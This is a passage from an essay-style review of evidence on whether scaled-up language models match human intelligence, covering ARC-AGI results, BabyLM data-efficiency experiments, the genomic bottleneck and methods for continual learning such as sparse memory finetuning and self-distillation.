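Human cases also make it hard to decide how much a zero on one ability should count. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories of new events, but they can still hold a conversation and reason about a problem in front of them. Most of them could not manage a job or live alone, but few people would say that they have no general intelligence. This suggests that Fourati is right to penalise a missing ability heavily, but that a measure goes too far if it falls to zero whenever one ability is missing.

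The profile itself is the most useful result, and none of these objections undermines it. Even if human test theory is a poor guide to how a machine's abilities are related, a model that can't remember yesterday's conversation still can't do something that nearly everyone can.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the leading definitions of AGI measure different things. Some measure performance on tasks, some compare a machine's profile with a person's, and Chollet's measures how efficiently a system learns. Aguilera Briones applied several definitions to the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the definitions based on performance supported the claim. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration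 than a finding. Astra has since complicated the result by outdoing people on the only efficiency measure that ARC-AGI-3 uses, though ARC Prize still did not call it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, and a test can cover only a small sample of those skills.

### Imitating people's choices

A system can also be human-like in a stricter sense, by making the choices people make, including their mistakes. Astra's play in the games was not very human-like by this standard, since it used about half as many moves as people did. Centaur, a model described in *Nature* in July 2025, was built to respond as people do. Its developers further trained an existing language model on data from psychological experiments. According to SciTechDaily, they said it could reproduce human-like responses in 160 tasks, including tests of decision-making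 and self-control. Some people saw it as a step towards a single model of the human mind.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University doubted that Centaur understood the tasks. In a December 2025 paper, they replaced each task's description with the instruction "Please choose option A." Anyone who understood this would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct in the original experiments. Liu and Ding concluded that it had probably overfitted, meaning it had learned patterns peculiar to its training data instead of what the questions meant.

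A model could predict people's choices well without using the instructions they were given. Suppose volunteers choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and 80% of the time they stay with whichever machine paid out last. A model that has learned only this habit will predict their choices quite well. But it will make the same predictions when the volunteers are told to pick machine A, even though they would obey at once.

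Liu and Ding's result is strong evidence against treating Centaur as a general model of human thought, because people's behaviour depends so heavily on what they believe they have been asked to do. It is much weaker evidence about language models in general. Ordinary chatbots, which developers train to follow instructions, would have no trouble choosing option A. Centaur's extra training rewarded it for matching recorded choices, and if every description in the training data came with the usual behaviour, it could ignore the descriptions without losing any reward. The problem may therefore lie in this training and not in the kind of network. Researchers could test that explanation by training a model on experiments in which small changes to the instructions changed people's behaviour.

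The results for Centaur and Astra also show that matching people's choices and matching their abilities are separate goals. Centaur predicted what people did in 160 experiments but failed to follow a four-word instruction. Astra beat people at a game that was new to both, though it did not play the way a person would.

### What counts as a scaled-up language model

Whether these results support scaling depends partly on what Astra is. Between about 2019 and 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, with few changes to the design. The models of 2026 combine several other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to long research on pretraining (the stage of learning to predict text), on reinforcement learning, which is training with rewards, and on alignment, which is training a model to do what people intend. The harnesses then add software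 around the finished network. The evidence from the ARC tests differs for each step:

| System | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | Prediction of text, scaled up | Still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 |
| Reasoning model | Training and methods for working through a problem before answering | Led the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 |
| Astra in the Standard harness | Notes that the model carries from move to move | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 |
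| Astra in the Provider Adapter | Earlier reasoning, kept and condensed | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also lists base language models separately from reasoning systems. If "a scaled-up language model" means only a larger network trained on more text, the results so far are discouraging. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the latest base models still could not handle puzzles from 2019 that people solve in about 30 seconds.

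That definition is narrower than most people's, though. ChatGPT has relied on training with human feedback since its release, and people still call the network behind it a language model. Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, both for their working and for their answers. Developers have also scaled up training with rewards, much as they scaled up training on text. It seems reasonable to call Astra's network a scaled-up language model, but its success doesn't prove that more text and more parameters alone would have been enough.

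The software around a model, called a harness, is harder to classify. It can contain a great deal of its designer's own intelligence. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that a Duke University team had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The team had apparently supplied a method that suited some games and not others. OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about games and only preserves and condenses the model's own work. Developers can also train a model to do what such additions do. Researchers first got language models to reason step by step by changing the prompt, and developers later trained models to do it unprompted.

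Some systems depart further from scaling. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a network of only 4 billion parameters, compared with the 18% that Fourati cites for the much more expensive GPT-5 Pro. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough. The small network's developers trained it on many artificial puzzles and also used test-time training, in which a network keeps adjusting its parameters while it works on the test. Test-time training departs from the usual practice of keeping a language model's parameters fixed in use, but it adds nothing biological.

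The claim that the brain's detail is unnecessary doesn't depend on what these systems are called. Nobody developed rewards, notes, condensed conversations or test-time training by copying neurons in detail, so everything these systems achieve supports the claim. The harness results do suggest that some of the brain's functions matter. Astra improved from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its train of thought, as brains normally do. Engineers provided this function with ordinary software, without copying how the brain does it.

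The claim that scaling is sufficient depends heavily on what counts as a language model. In the narrow version, a larger network trained on more text would be enough. This can be tested and has done badly so far. The broad version also allows new kinds of training and any amount of added software. It is more plausible but harder to refute, because supporters can respond to any failure by adding another component and still call the result a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, suggest supplying the missing long-term memory with a small add-on module that would continually adjust a model's weights to absorb new experience. If this worked, the system would contain no more biological detail than GPT-5 did, but its success would come from a change of method as well as from scale.

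## Experiments on how much data learning takes

Children learn to talk from much less language than language models are trained on, and researchers have tried to measure, reduce and explain the difference.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of how much speech children hear vary widely. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of about 13,000 words a day, or roughly 390,000 a month, while *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million a month. Sapient Intelligence (2026) says language models are usually trained on 4 to 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 3 to 27 trillion words. The company promotes a model that needs less data, so it has a reason to emphasize how much other models use, but academic researchers also give figures in the trillions.

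| What the child hears | Total by age 10 | Total by age 13 | Model's words as a multiple of the total at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 words a month | 12 million | 16 million | 190,000 to 1.7 million |
| 13,000 words a day | 47 million | 62 million | 49,000 to 440,000 |
| 1 million words a month | 120 million | 156 million | 19,000 to 170,000 |

These totals assume that children keep hearing words at the same rate, but the rates come from young children, and older children also read. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 350 million words for a college-age person. Even 3 trillion words is more than 8,000 times that figure.

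The ratio doesn't count what children learn from seeing and handling things and from other people's corrections. It also doesn't account for the fact that some of a language model's data goes toward learning law, medicine, programming and many languages, a range no 13-year-old covers.

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) removed much of that breadth by filtering educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens that match the American school curriculum up to fifth grade, when children are 10 or 11. It excluded facts and vocabulary that schools teach later. The resulting models could chat. Their training text was still more than 1,000 times what an 11-year-old has heard at 13,000 words a day, though that doesn't prove the models needed so much.

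Larger models did better on elementary mathematics but improved little on problems that needed more advanced skills. Training with rewards and giving examples in the prompt didn't help much with those problems either. The largest model had only 5 billion parameters, but the result suggests that adding parameters is a poor substitute for training material on skills like algebra, which most children also have to be taught.

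According to *Children, but not language models*, children also become more efficient learners as they grow older, getting more new words out of the same amount of speech. Language models showed no such acceleration, even when trained on speech addressed to children. This could explain part of the gap in how much data the two need, but it doesn't explain what makes children more efficient.

### Training on a child's ration of words

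The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits the training text of language models to roughly the number of words a child hears. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million. A child who hears 13,000 words a day would hear 10 million in about two years. The organisers supply a collection in which more than a quarter of the words are speech to children and another quarter are children's stories. Entrants may use other text if they stay within the limit.

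The organisers also limit how many times a model can go through its text, usually to 10 passes. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that entries that used more computation did better in 2024, and that children do not hear every sentence hundreds of times.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, is a grammar test of the kind AlKhamissi and colleagues used, in which a model has to give the higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair. Another, GLUE, gives the model some extra training and then tests, for example, whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. Other tests measure how human-like a model is, for example by checking whether the words it rates as improbable are the ones that slow readers down.

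Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, compared the 2025 entries with GPT-BERT, the winner from 2024, and with the older GPT-2 design. These are average scores on the language tests:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner | 58.3 | 58.4 |

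The 2025 winner in Strict-Small was trained to fill in words hidden from each passage, with a focus on the words that were hardest for it to predict. The winner in Strict was a diffusion model, which also learns to restore missing words. But no 2025 entry in Strict beat GPT-BERT, and the Strict-Small winner beat it by only one point. GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words did better than the GPT-2 design trained on 100 million. A better design can therefore greatly reduce the data a model needs, although most of that reduction was achieved before 2025.

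GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. Other parts of its design probably explain more of its lead than filling in blanks does, because a version that spent about 94% of its training on next-token prediction still scored 62.0 on the Strict track.

Some of the models trained on 100 million words matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on BLiMP, so the gap between children and models is much smaller for grammar than one would expect from the raw word counts. On GLUE, however, the small models fell short of both Llama and people. They were also barely better than chance at judging what is plausible in everyday situations. Charpentier and colleagues mention a separate study of whether models notice when a speaker is irrelevant or uninformative, in which models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

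The small models also cannot reliably pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. By the middle estimate, that is about 30 to 60 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Language models may need far more text than a child gets before they can learn from a few examples, as children do.

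### The 2026 round

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, recorded the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026, before the awards. Their own model led with an overall score of 42.25, just ahead of another team's 41.80. The tests had changed, so these totals can't be compared with those from 2025. Results on single tests are more informative. The table gives the range for 10 leading models, using simplified examples:

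| Test | Example of what a model has to know | Scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | "The keys are" is right and "the keys is" is wrong | 67% to 73% | 50% |
| Entity Tracking | Where a key is after someone moves it from a drawer to a box | 17% to 29% | About 20% |
| GlobalPIQA | Which everyday physical action would work | 36% to 41% | 37.5% |

The chance score for Entity Tracking assumes five possible answers, as in 2025. With 10 million words, these models had learned some grammar but very little about how objects behave. More text helps with grammar, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 2026 competition was 80.75% at the time.

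Yang and colleagues improved their model by condensing passages, which left room for more material. They also hid more of the nearby clues, so the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. If "drawer" usually appears near "key", a model can often predict where the key is without using the rest of the story, so it learns little about keeping track of objects.

In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a full-size language model to summarise and translate the training text for the multilingual track. With this text, a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, they scored 11 points above the baseline and ranked first when they submitted. But the full-size model had been trained on far more text than the competition allows. Such entries show that models learn more per word from well-chosen text, but they are weaker evidence that a machine could learn this well from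 a child's experience alone.

### Methods inspired by child development

Many entrants have tried to teach models more the way people teach children. The most popular method in 2025 was curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easy material. But Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the network's design or its training task worked better.

Speech addressed to children has given mixed results too. In 2021, Huebner and colleagues found that it could teach a language model English grammar better than the same amount of text for adults. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared such speech with Wikipedia text in English, French and German, using two training methods and three sets of grammar tests, and found no consistent advantage.

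Feedback from a teacher also did little to improve accuracy. A larger language model corrected the writing of one 2025 comparison model, which scored 54.1 on the language tests. The same GPT-2 design without a teacher scored 55.4, though the corrected model did better on the tests of human-likeness. Another team's teacher rated stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and its learner scored 54.4. No entry that used images has yet beaten the organisers' baselines, but very few teams have tried.

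So methods inspired by child development have helped less than ordinary engineering. But these experiments imitated how children are taught without imitating how a child's brain learns. The brain might learn in a way that benefits from simple speech or a parent's correction, even though a transformer gets little from either.

### Limited data with ample computation

Data efficiency also matters to developers because they may run out of new text before they run out of computing power. One remedy is to train a model on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that, for its models and data, up to four passes were almost as useful as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of each further pass fell quickly. Four passes over 100 million words would be at most as useful as about 400 million new words, while even the smaller training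 sets of full-size models hold about 3 trillion.

More passes eventually lead to overfitting, which Liu and Ding suspected in Centaur. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that Kim and colleagues made substantial further gains in 2025 with two remedies, heavy regularisation (such as a strong penalty on large weights) and ensembling (training several networks and combining their predictions). Both use extra computation to get more out of the same text, and neither has much to do with biological detail.

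Sapient Intelligence claims a much larger reduction in training data for HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion parameters that it calls brain-inspired. The model repeats its internal calculations before it produces an answer. By its own figures, Sapient trained the model on 40 billion tokens for about $1,000, and the model scored 56.2% on MATH, a test of mathematical problems. The training data consisted of structured tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, so the model was trained on the kind of task Sapient tested it on. Even this smaller training set is about 500 times as much language as a 13-year-old has heard, by the middle estimate.

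### Whether evolution supplied the missing training

Perhaps a child needs so little data because evolution has already done most of the training. Some animal behavior is certainly innate. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a spider can build a web soon after birth and a monkey already fears snakes.

But whatever evolution learned about building brains has to reach the next generation mainly through the genome, which is small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A list of the brain's connections would be vastly larger. Naming one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so naming the target of each of 100 trillion connections would take

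$$10^{14} \times \log_2(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. If each neuron's targets came from only 10,000 neighbours, the list would still be about 220,000 times too long. A language model with a trillion 8-bit parameters is about 1,300 times too large to fit in the genome. Much of the genome is used for the basic running of cells, so only part of it can be specific to the brain.

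The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck. Animals cannot inherit a brain's wiring connection by connection, so they inherit rules for growing it. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether compact rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything.

In one experiment, a small "genomic" network generated the weights of a larger one. Each unit in the larger network had a label, and the small network took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. For example, suppose a million connections link 1,000 units to another 1,000. A 10-digit binary label can identify each unit on either side, so the small network needs 20 inputs. With 50 hidden units and one output, it has about 1,100 parameters, or roughly one for every 900 connections.

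Shuvaev and colleagues found that they could compress networks by several orders of magnitude in this way, and that the rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. The compressed wiring also helped the networks learn new tasks on harder problems, but not on simple ones. Compression seems to have discarded some details of the original task and kept what was useful for other tasks too.

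The experiment makes it plausible that a small genome gives a child a good start. But the researchers used ordinary training to find the wiring they compressed, and their tasks were far simpler than language. Evolution may have made children fast learners, but the genome can't contain most of what they learn, such as the vocabulary of English or the rules of chess, because children can learn any language and most of what people know is far too recent to have evolved.

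### Marblestone's proposal about rewards

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, offers a more specific explanation. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that evolution may have shaped the signals the brain learns from more than it shaped the brain's architecture. Most of a language model's training uses one simple error signal, based on how well the model predicts the next token. Marblestone suspects that brains have many such signals, for different regions and different stages of childhood, which together act as a built-in curriculum.

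He draws on the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses and innate reactions, and might make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch from all the other information in the brain. Eventually, hearing "there's a spider on your back" can trigger the same reaction, even though evolution never encoded the word "spider".

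Similar signals could make a baby pay attention to faces, or make a child want the approval of knowledgeable adults. Both would steer the child towards useful data, and both would fit through the genomic bottleneck. Patel compares a reward to a line of computer code and imagines a thousand such lines. At 80 characters each, they would take up 80 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the genome.

Marblestone's main evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. These surveys found far more varied and unusual types in the regions he assigns to steering than in the cortex. He argues that innate circuits need distinctive cells so that the right ones can recognise each other and connect, whereas a general learning system can repeat the same few types. The finding fits his proposal but could have another explanation, because the same regions control breathing, temperature and hormones,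 which could also require many cell types.

He calls the idea a "personal hunch" and accepts that architecture may matter too. He wants to test it by mapping the entire mouse brain. If he is right, the map should show many innate circuits in the steering regions that send training signals to the cortex, and a fairly uniform plan across the cortex. If areas of the cortex start out with very different specialised wiring, that would suggest architecture matters more than he suspects.

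Engineers could also test the idea without a map by training identical networks on the same 100 million words and the same recordings of a child's surroundings, but giving only some of them extra rewards for attending to faces, voices or surprising events. If the rewarded networks needed much less data to perform as well as the others, rewards would explain part of the gap. BabyLM's experiments with teachers were a very limited version of this test, because the teachers judged only text.

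Marblestone's proposal would count against scaling next-token prediction alone, but it wouldn't make brain emulation necessary. A programmer could write a reward for attending to faces without simulating the hypothalamus. Working out which rewards to write might still take a lot of neuroscience.

### Where inefficient learning matters

If "human-like" means learning as people do, the gap between how much data children and language models need is strong evidence that today's models are not human-like. Differences in what children and models learn may explain part of the gap, but the BabyLM results suggest that models trained on about as many words as a child hears still lack much of a child's common sense.

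The gap matters much less for matching what people can do. A developer can train a model once on trillions of words and then copy it, so an inefficient method can still work as long as the data exist. In mathematics and programming, developers can also generate more data.

Low data efficiency hurts performance where data are scarce, such as in a language with few written texts, a disease with a handful of known cases, or a job whose methods nobody has written down. A model may still do well in these areas by applying what it learned elsewhere. Astra had not seen the private ARC-AGI-3 games before, yet it needed about half as many moves as people did. If evolution counts as part of a person's training, it is fair to consider how much new data a model needs after its own training. Astra's results suggest that a model can need very little for small games.

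## Experiments on learning and remembering after training

A language model that works out how to play a new game in one conversation normally has to work it out again in the next. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it does not retain what it learns from one conversation to the next. Researchers have tried to address this with saved notes, longer context windows and several ways of changing a model's parameters after training.

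### What a deployed model keeps

Suppose an office worker tells a language model on Monday that a supplier accepts orders only before noon. The software adds the sentence to the context window, so the model's advice about orders is correct for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday, a new conversation starts with an empty window and unchanged parameters, and the model gives the same advice it would have given before it was told the rule. It can use the rule again only if someone saved it as text and the software puts it back into the window.

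A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 96,000 words, roughly what a young child hears in a week. A window of a million tokens would hold what the child hears in about two months.

### The comparison with H.M.

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues compare deployed language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. Surgeons treated his severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. According to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, he could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom afterwards, although his personality and general knowledge were intact. *Memory, modelling and Marr* notes that he could still hold information for a few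 minutes. Similarly, a language model can use what is in its context window.

H.M. could still learn some skills, which limits the comparison with a language model. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember seeing the task before. He also learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) describes a general pattern in which damage to the hippocampus impairs new memories of facts and events but not the learning of simple movements. A language model with fixed parameters can't retain either kind of learning, so in this respect it is more limited than H.M. was.

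Skill and factual knowledge are not entirely separate, though. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. Saved notes could give a model the equivalent of those instructions, but not of his practice. However, a model can take in hundreds of pages of notes at the start of each conversation, which H.M. could not have done.

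### Why new training erases old knowledge

One remedy is to keep training the model on whatever people tell it, but training a network on something new can destroy much of what it learned before. Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in the 1980s.

A network with one unit is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the unit gives advice about tipping. One input is always 1, because the customer is always in a restaurant. The other input, $u$, is 1 if the restaurant is in the United States and 0 if it is in Japan. The output should be 1 ("leave a tip") in the United States and −1 ("don't") in Japan:

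$$\text{output} = w_{\text{restaurant}} + w_{\text{US}}\,u$$

Both weights start at zero. Training changes them in small steps until the current example comes out right:

| Training so far | Restaurant weight | US weight | Output for the US | Output for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then Japan only | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| One more round of each | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
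| Many more rounds | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

After training on Japan, the unit gives the wrong advice for the United States. The last row shows that it could have learned both rules, but both tasks use the restaurant weight, and the training on Japan included no American examples to correct the damage. Alternating between the two tasks solves the problem because each extra round halves the remaining error.

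The same thing happens on a much larger scale in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they let all the parameters change, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters, it fell by 71%.

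Developers can mix old training data with the new to preserve what a model has learned, as in the last rows of the table. Lin and colleagues accept that this works but object that the more a model has learned, the more old data has to be mixed in. A model has also been through several rounds of training with different aims, and a developer would have to include data from all of them.

### How brains may avoid the problem

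In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains solve this problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in patterns of active neurons that overlap very little, so a new memory does not disturb the old ones. It then replays these memories to the cortex, which changes its connections slowly and combines the new material with what it already holds. In one simulation, they trained a network on facts about various animals and then added penguins, which are birds but can't fly. Training it only on penguins damaged what it had learned about other animals, while mixing penguins in with the other animals took longer but did little harm.

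Later experiments support parts of this theory. Recordings from rodents show the hippocampus replaying recent experience in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. During sleep, these bursts coincide with particular rhythms in the cortex. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used small electrical pulses to interrupt the ripples in resting and sleeping rats, and the rats did worse at learning where to find food in a maze. This experiment is better evidence than the recordings alone because it suggests that the ripples help to form memories, but it does not show exactly what passes from the hippocampus to the cortex.

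H.M.'s case may fit the theory too. If the cortex can learn slowly without much help from the hippocampus, he could have learned the layout of his house just by walking the same route every day. People with healthy brains also forget, but they do so gradually and often in useful ways, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

### Saved notes and longer windows

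The simplest fix leaves the parameters alone and saves text. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers let Mistral Large, a French language model, keep notes while it attempted 97 tasks four times each. The tasks depended on knowledge that the model lacked:

| Notes available to the model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13 |
| From its own experience | 10.3% | 16 |
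| From instruction | 17.0% | 32 |
| From another model, Claude Sonnet | 28.9% | 51 |

The last row shows that one model can use another's notes immediately, an advantage that brains don't have. But even with the best notes, the model failed most of its attempts.

Notes don't change the model's parameters, so they can't cause catastrophic forgetting there, but new notes can still displace old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by a team from Berkeley and elsewhere, compares eight methods on the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It improved the model's answers to financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after it moved on to biology. A system that stores every note separately would avoid this if it could identify and retrieve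 the relevant ones.

A longer context window makes retrieval less necessary, but it requires more computation. In standard attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Material in the window can also interfere with other material. Behrouz and colleagues gave language models texts for learning two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and tested how well they translated each into English. A standard model did reasonably well when given the texts for one language at a time. When it was given both in succession, its scores fell almost to the level it reached without any texts.

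### Changing only a few parameters

Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by choosing which parameters to change. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of adjustable numbers. Each lookup reads only 32 slots, and training changes only the slots that matter most for the new fact. To find them, the researchers gave every slot a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{c}{C} \times \ln\frac{B+1}{b+1}$$

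Here $c$ is the number of times the model reads the slot while processing the new material, and $C$ is the total for all slots. $B$ is a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and $b$ is the number of those batches for which the model reads the same slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the reads on the new material. If the model reads the first slot for all 1,000 ordinary batches, the logarithm is zero, so the slot's score is zero and training doesn't change it. That slot probably holds something general, such as grammar. If the model reads the second slot for only nine batches, the logarithm is 4.6 and the score is 0.046, which makes that slot a good place to store the new fact.

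When training changed 500 slots at a time, the model learned the 1,000 trivia facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on the general questions fell by only 11%. However, the researchers trained it on 64 paraphrases of each fact rather than a single statement, which is another sign of how much data these networks need.

Two 2026 studies added such memories to existing models. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), ordinary retraining severely damaged a model's mathematical reasoning, while the sparse method caused little forgetting. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on medical exam questions. With the sparse method, its score rose by 2.5 points, and two measures of its older abilities changed by no more than about a point. LoRA and full retraining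 gave larger gains but caused more forgetting, so changing very little of a model may also limit how much it learns. The evidence for the sparse method mostly concerns facts, and nobody has yet shown that it can build a complex skill.

### Memories that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, take more direct inspiration from the brain. In their view, a standard language model changes at only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the parameters that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Brain rhythms run at many speeds, from fast waves linked to the senses to slow ones linked to storing memories. The team's design, Hope, therefore has several memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they hold. Slower blocks keep it for longer and can sometimes restore part of what a fast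 block has lost.

The researchers adapted two of Meta's Llama models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, to work this way. In the Manchu and Kalamang test, adding levels of memory steadily reduced the interference. With three extra levels, the model translated almost as well after learning both languages in succession as the standard model did after learning each separately. Hope also did better than rival methods at sorting customers' questions when new categories kept arriving. Translation takes some skill as well as memory for words, so these results go further than the trivia experiments.

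These tests are still short, and Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is "not 'solved' in general". They think any network of limited size has to forget some things to make room for new information. Hope imitates only the rapid stage of memory storage that follows an experience, and leaves out replay during sleep.

### Training at the time of use

Test-time training, which the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition used, can also help a model handle long texts. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model predicts each next token as it reads a long text and uses its errors to adjust its parameters, which compresses the text into them. Its developers chose its starting parameters so that these adjustments would work well. With 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention.

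This method is mainly an alternative to a long context window, and prediction and speed on one long text are weak evidence about memory over months. The Berkeley comparison included another version that undoes its changes after each input, so it neither forgot nor accumulated anything from one stage to the next.

### Letting a model teach itself

Some of the strongest results of 2026 come from a method called self-distillation. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model sees a question together with an expert's answer. As the student, it sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. In a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of problems on its own and 100% when shown an expert's example, so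 the student had a lot to learn from the teacher.

The method causes less forgetting because the teacher is the same model and answers in much the same style. By a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the teacher was about half as far from the original model as a model trained directly on the experts' answers. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in succession: answering science questions, choosing tools and reasoning about medical cases. The model improved at each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary training, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

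They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training:

| Method | Answers with every detail right | Indirect questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article placed in the context window | 91% | 100% |

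To answer an indirect question, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, a model has to use the facts as well as repeat them. A model trained with self-distillation did almost as well without the article as a model that could read the article while answering.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the model still loses some older abilities. It also works badly when the model has to change its whole way of answering, for example by starting to write out its reasoning. Its results improved with model size. With 3 billion parameters, self-distillation did worse than ordinary training on the science questions, but it did 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion, probably because larger models make better use of the example. If that trend continues, scaling would make self-distillation more effective, though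 it would not remove the need for it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to learning from rewards. A model trained this way on a set of programming problems lost less of its other abilities, relative to what it gained, than one trained with GRPO, a widely used reward-based method.

### No method is best at everything

A model that keeps learning must update some of its old knowledge as well as remember the rest. The Berkeley comparison tested this with four monthly versions of Wikipedia. A model had to learn the facts that had changed and retain the others. A form of self-distillation, which had been the best method for accumulating unrelated skills, did badly here. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO handled the changes better than the other methods that alter parameters, but it failed at predicting share prices from companies'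 annual reports, a task where correct answers are often due to luck.

The self-distillation result is weaker evidence against Shenfeld's method than it seems. In the Berkeley version, the teacher was the model from the previous stage and was not given an expert's example. Such a teacher has no information about the change, so it pulls the student back towards the outdated fact. Shenfeld's teacher would have been given the new fact.

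The most lifelike test used a copy of Gmail and tasks in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then attaching it to a particular email. A file of written advice from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's completion rate on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. A smaller model completed none of them at first, but 40% after the researchers trained it on a stronger model's successful attempts. Even then, it completed only 6.7% of ten-step sequences. Saved text and new training can therefore both improve a practical skill, but neither made these models reliable on longer tasks.

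### What the methods borrow from the brain

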